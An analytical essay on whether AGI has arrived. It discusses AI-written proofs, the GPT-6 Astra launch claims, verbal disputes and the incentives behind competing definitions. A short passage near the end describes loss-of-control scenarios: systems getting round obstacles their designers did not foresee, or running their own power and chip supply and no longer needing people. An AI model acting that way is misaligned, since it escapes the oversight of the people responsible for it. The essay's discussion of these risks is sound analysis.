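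The point about obscurity is now out of date, because AI has since solved well-studied problems. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Under this hypothesis, a basic kind of logic puzzle called 3-SAT takes exponentially long to solve in the worst case, and researchers had relied on it in a large body of work on hard problems. In November Anthropic and OpenAI both released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the famous P ≠ NP problem. Mathematicians had been trying to prove VP ≠ VNP since the late 1970s, and Fortnow called it the year's most important result in his field so far.

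The proofs also make much of what Quattrociocchi and colleagues wrote about long reasoning and human help outdated. Anthropic reported that a Claude model found the central algorithm of its own refutation of the hypothesis without any human input. A program called Lean could check the proofs, so the models did not need a mathematician to find their mistakes. People had posed the questions, but that is true of most problems mathematicians work on.

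It is harder to judge whether the models merely recombined known techniques. Human mathematicians also build most proofs from techniques they have learned. If a combination had escaped every expert for more than forty years, finding it required more than speed. By the standard in the *Nature* article, results like these put the models in the superhuman tier, at least in mathematics.

But the proofs have no bearing on the missing scans or the overconfident ratings of news sources, where no program can check the answers as Lean checks a proof. Someone who thinks LLMs are unreliable when evidence is thin could accept every proof and still hold that view. Settling that part of the argument would require repeating the medical and news studies with current models.

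Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cite economic evidence, such as an estimate that AI would raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. Such figures depend on how fast firms adopt new tools and how much they gain from them, so they are poor evidence for or against AI's intelligence. The claim that AI could do only a small fraction of the tasks in typical jobs is more relevant, but it relies on research from 2023, and scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen steeply since then.

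### "AGI has arrived"

The next dispute began on 3 September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). He thought people might later date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model. In the spring he had still described AGI as being in the future, saying in Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that text models were "going to go to AGI".

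Brockman was more cautious in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He called AGI "this blurry thing" and said that OpenAI had once expected a single moment that everyone would recognise, which hadn't happened. He thought that Astra, the model before it or the one after it would cross most people's threshold. The interviewer suggested that AGI might require a model that goes on learning. Brockman replied that the important thing is that a system can learn from its users and adapt to their needs, whether it does so by changing its network or by writing notes to itself. This defines AGI by results and is close to general problem-solving, but he didn't say how much learning would be enough.

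Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, was less cautious when he wrote on X on 6 September that "AGI has arrived". The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) explains that he was replying to the head of Crusoe, the company that built OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, who had called the town "the birthplace of AGI". Huang had made a similar claim in March, using a test supplied by his interviewer, Lex Fridman. Fortune (2026) reports that Fridman asked whether AI could start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion. Huang said that it could do so now, and added that Fridman hadn't said the company must stay that valuable. The March claim at least rested on a test, but the test is odd because an unintelligent person might pass it by luck, while nearly all intelligent people would fail.

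The AGI Society noted that in September there was no test. The Next Web reports that Brockman used OpenAI's phrase "generally smarter than humans", but that does little to define one. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asked Information Age which humans the phrase meant, and smarter at what.

The Society therefore compared Astra's published results with tests that researchers had proposed. OpenAI had reported scores of 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems; 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use; and 41.4% on AutomationBench. The same score means quite different things on different tests, so these results together don't settle whether Astra is an AGI. For Turing's imitation game, the Society could list only evidence from earlier GPT models. Astra had no results for many other proposed tests, including the coffee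 test, in which a machine has to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee.

The comparison also shows how easily people credit one system with another's abilities. Within days of the launch, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for flowing liquids and gases. A more capable internal model had produced the proposed proof, and Astra had only helped to formalise and check it. If AGI is a single system, producing that proof doesn't count among Astra's abilities.

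Toby Walsh, chief scientist of an AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he would eat his hat if nobody could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He is probably right, because Astra has no hands and can't do simple physical tasks that a child can. But those tasks make his bet a poor test of general intelligence, unless he limits it to things an eight-year-old could do at a keyboard.

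### Whether the dispute is only about words

Walsh and Huang may agree on everything Astra can do. *Turing cycles*, a reply to the *Nature* article, calls human-level intelligence a "grab bag of abilities", so AI has it in one sense but not in another. This suggests that the whole argument might be about the meaning of a word.

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), offers a way to find out whether a dispute is verbal. He calls a dispute verbal if it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what some expression means. His opening example comes from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree stays between them. Everyone agrees about who moved where, but whether the man goes round the squirrel depends on what "go round" means. He does if it means being to the north of the squirrel, then the east, the south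 and the west, but not if it means being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it, because the squirrel always faces him.

Chalmers's test is to ban the disputed word and see whether the parties can still state a disagreement that was part of the original dispute. If they can, the dispute was at least partly about the world; otherwise, it was probably verbal. The test can fail when a word is so basic that no other words can replace it. Chalmers thinks some moral words may be like this, so that people who couldn't use the word "good" might be unable to state a real disagreement.

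Apart from using the term "AGI," Huang wrote in his post that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips and that 400,000 more are coming. Walsh has no reason to deny this, and Huang doesn't deny in the post that an eight-year-old can do things Astra can't. Judging by the post, they disagree only about what "AGI" means.

The dispute over the *Nature* article, by contrast, is partly about what LLMs can do. When two people define a term differently, Chalmers suggests replacing it with a separate term for each definition. We might use "exam-AGI" for expert results on tests in many subjects, and "field-AGI" for coping reliably with unfamiliar situations outside tests. Quattrociocchi and colleagues accept that LLMs do very well on tests, so both sides could agree that the models have exam-AGI, or something close to it. They would still disagree about field-AGI, but experiments can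 reduce that disagreement. Chen told Johnson that the question is whether LLMs show "the flexible, general competence characteristic of human thought", and he thinks they do. Quattrociocchi and colleagues think the models break down when conditions change.

Maudlin's disagreement with Chen is the hardest to classify. Maudlin would deny that Block's lookup table was intelligent even if it never gave a bad answer, so no further fact about its answers could change his mind. He and Chen may disagree only about what the word "intelligence" means. Alternatively, "intelligence" may be one of Chalmers's exceptions, but this seems unlikely because we can describe learning, reasoning and reaching goals without using the word. "Understanding" and "consciousness" are more plausible exceptions, and they may be what some of the critics care about most.

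Chalmers's method needs some care. *(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited* warns that anyone who calls a philosophical debate merely verbal bears a heavy burden of proof, since this implies that careful people have been wasting their time. Vermeulen (2018), in *Verbal Disputes and the Varieties of Verbalness*, argues that accounts like Chalmers's, which focus on the meaning of the disputed sentence, miss some kinds of verbal dispute. Neither point affects the result for field-AGI, where a disagreement about the facts clearly remains.

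Chalmers also recognises that arguing about a word can be worthwhile. Whether an act counts as murder may decide what happens to someone in court. Words such as "torture" and "terrorism" imply a judgement, so people who agree on every detail of an act may still have good reason to argue over what to call it. "AGI" is also such a word, because it suggests that something historic has happened, and until April 2026 it also had consequences under OpenAI's contract with Microsoft.

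### A contested word and its moving goalposts

The philosopher W. B. Gallie used the term "essentially contested" for concepts in politics, art and morality that competent people will keep disputing however much evidence they have, because applying the word is partly a way of praising something. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* suggests that intelligence shares several features with these concepts. The word is a compliment, it covers many different abilities, and people on each side know that others use it differently. The paper leaves open whether intelligence also meets another of Gallie's conditions, that all sides recognise a common example.

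Human beings are a good candidate for that example, since nearly everyone in this dispute considers them generally intelligent. But the comparison with art or democracy is limited, because evidence has changed minds about AI more than Gallie's account would lead us to expect. Seeing a machine play chess well convinced nearly everyone that doing so doesn't take general intelligence. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that AI researchers have been repeating psychologists' long argument about general intelligence in people, mostly without referring to it. Psychologists never settled that argument, but they learned a good deal about memory and reasoning while having it.

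*Definitional alignment* tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. The claim held only under definitions based on task performance. It did not hold under definitions based on levels of ability, human intelligence tests or learning new skills, and there was too little evidence to judge it under economic definitions. The evidence dated from 2024 and 2025, before Astra worked out the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 in fewer moves than people, so the verdict on learning new skills would now be less clear-cut.

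This kind of disagreement mattered less when machines were further behind. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, argues that a vague term does more harm as one gets closer to the thing it names. Someone setting out from Rome can head for "the north of England", but a driver who has reached Leeds needs a more precise destination. Helen Toner, who works on AI policy, makes a similar argument in detail, calling AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. In the early 2000s every system was so far from all of these ideas that the term was useful for distinguishing the goal from programs that could only filter spam or read postcodes. Today's systems meet some definitions and fall well short of others. People had expected machines to meet all the definitions at about the same time, which assumed that their abilities would improve evenly, but some abilities have improved faster than others.

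The different definitions also explain why each side accuses the other of changing the standard. Marcus and his colleagues say that Chen and colleagues lowered it. *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, from the consultancy Forrester, accuses Marcus of raising it. Marcus had helped write the definition based on ten human abilities, but when he answered Huang he used ten tasks from a bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage. Forrester thinks several of those tasks would require superintelligence.

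Changing a test isn't always cheating. Suppose a swimming teacher assumes that any child who can cross the pool can swim, then sees one cross it by walking along the bottom. If she moves the test to the deep end, it's because the old test was poor evidence of swimming, not because she has changed her mind about what swimming is. Critics who once relied on the Turing test and now ask for more can defend the change in the same way, if they always meant something beyond passing for human. This defense doesn't work for critics who first asked for competence in most subjects and then, when a machine had it, asked for a scientific revolution.

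The surest protection against changing the standard later is to commit to a test in advance, as Marcus and Brundage did. They wrote down ten tasks and agreed that completing at least eight would be strong evidence that a system is general. Marcus can't make the tasks harder now, though Forrester may be right that they are already too hard.

People also have personal and commercial reasons to prefer one definition to another. According to The Next Web, Nvidia invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February 2026, and the next models will run on Nvidia's chips. Crusoe is raising money, and lenders may like the idea of the birthplace of AGI. Marcus asked publicly whether Huang had a financial incentive, as Fortune (2026) reported, and called the post "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". Critics have a stake too, because conceding would embarrass a well-known sceptic. The AI Now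 Institute argues that people who warn of catastrophe help the companies by making the technology sound supremely powerful. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, recently dismissed AGI as an "irrelevant marketing term". That position suits a company that would rather not have others decide when it has succeeded.

None of this makes their claims false, but it is a reason not to let someone with a stake in the answer choose the definition, just as we wouldn't let a car maker write its own crash test. A test also has to be open to inspection, and Huang's announcement included nothing that others could inspect.

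### Choosing a definition for a purpose

Toner would rather people stop using the term "AGI" and name the particular change they have in mind. Benjamin Todd similarly asks what definitions are for in *Do we already have AGI?*. Both are sensible starting points, because people who ask whether AGI has arrived usually want to know something else.

Someone forecasting jobs wants to know which work employers will give to machines. Todd considers the standard that you would rather hire an AI than a person for almost any job, and thinks AI clearly hasn't met it. This standard is much more useful to a forecaster than an exam score, because it includes reliability, cost and the awkward parts of a job that no test covers. Forecasters still have to apply it to each occupation separately, because translators and roofers face very different prospects and a single date for AGI would mislead at least one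 of those groups. For jobs that don't exist yet, general problem-solving is the better guide, since a standard based on existing jobs can't show whether a machine will adapt to new ones.

Generality matters less for judging some dangers. A program that could only design viruses would be extremely dangerous, but it wouldn't count as AGI under any definition. For fraud, even a short conversation is enough, since a swindler needs a stranger's trust for only a few minutes. The danger that people might lose control of a system does depend on general problem-solving, because it depends on whether the system can get round obstacles its designers didn't foresee. Whether the system means what it says makes no difference to that danger. Toner's list includes AI that could carry out all AI research, which might make progress much faster, and AI that could run its own power stations and chip factories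 and would therefore no longer need people.

AI Snake Oil, a newsletter by computer scientists, argued in 2025 that a company's declaration of AGI would have no practical consequences for businesses, policymakers or safety, whatever definition it used. This was too strong at the time, because such a declaration could have affected Microsoft's rights, but it is nearly correct today. A regulator has no good reason to wait for agreement about AGI before acting on a dangerous model.

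For someone studying minds, the main question is how a system produces its answers, which an employer can ignore. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) argues that rising scores don't show that a system has the structure general intelligence needs, because the available tests don't cover all of it. A psychologist would want to know whether a model solves a puzzle in anything like the way a child does, and would learn as much from its mistakes as from its successes. Thick expression matters here too. A philosopher who wants to know whether there is anyone there to talk to can hardly avoid asking whether the system intends people to recognise its intentions, though a patient choosing a hospital doesn't need to know this about its diagnostic program.
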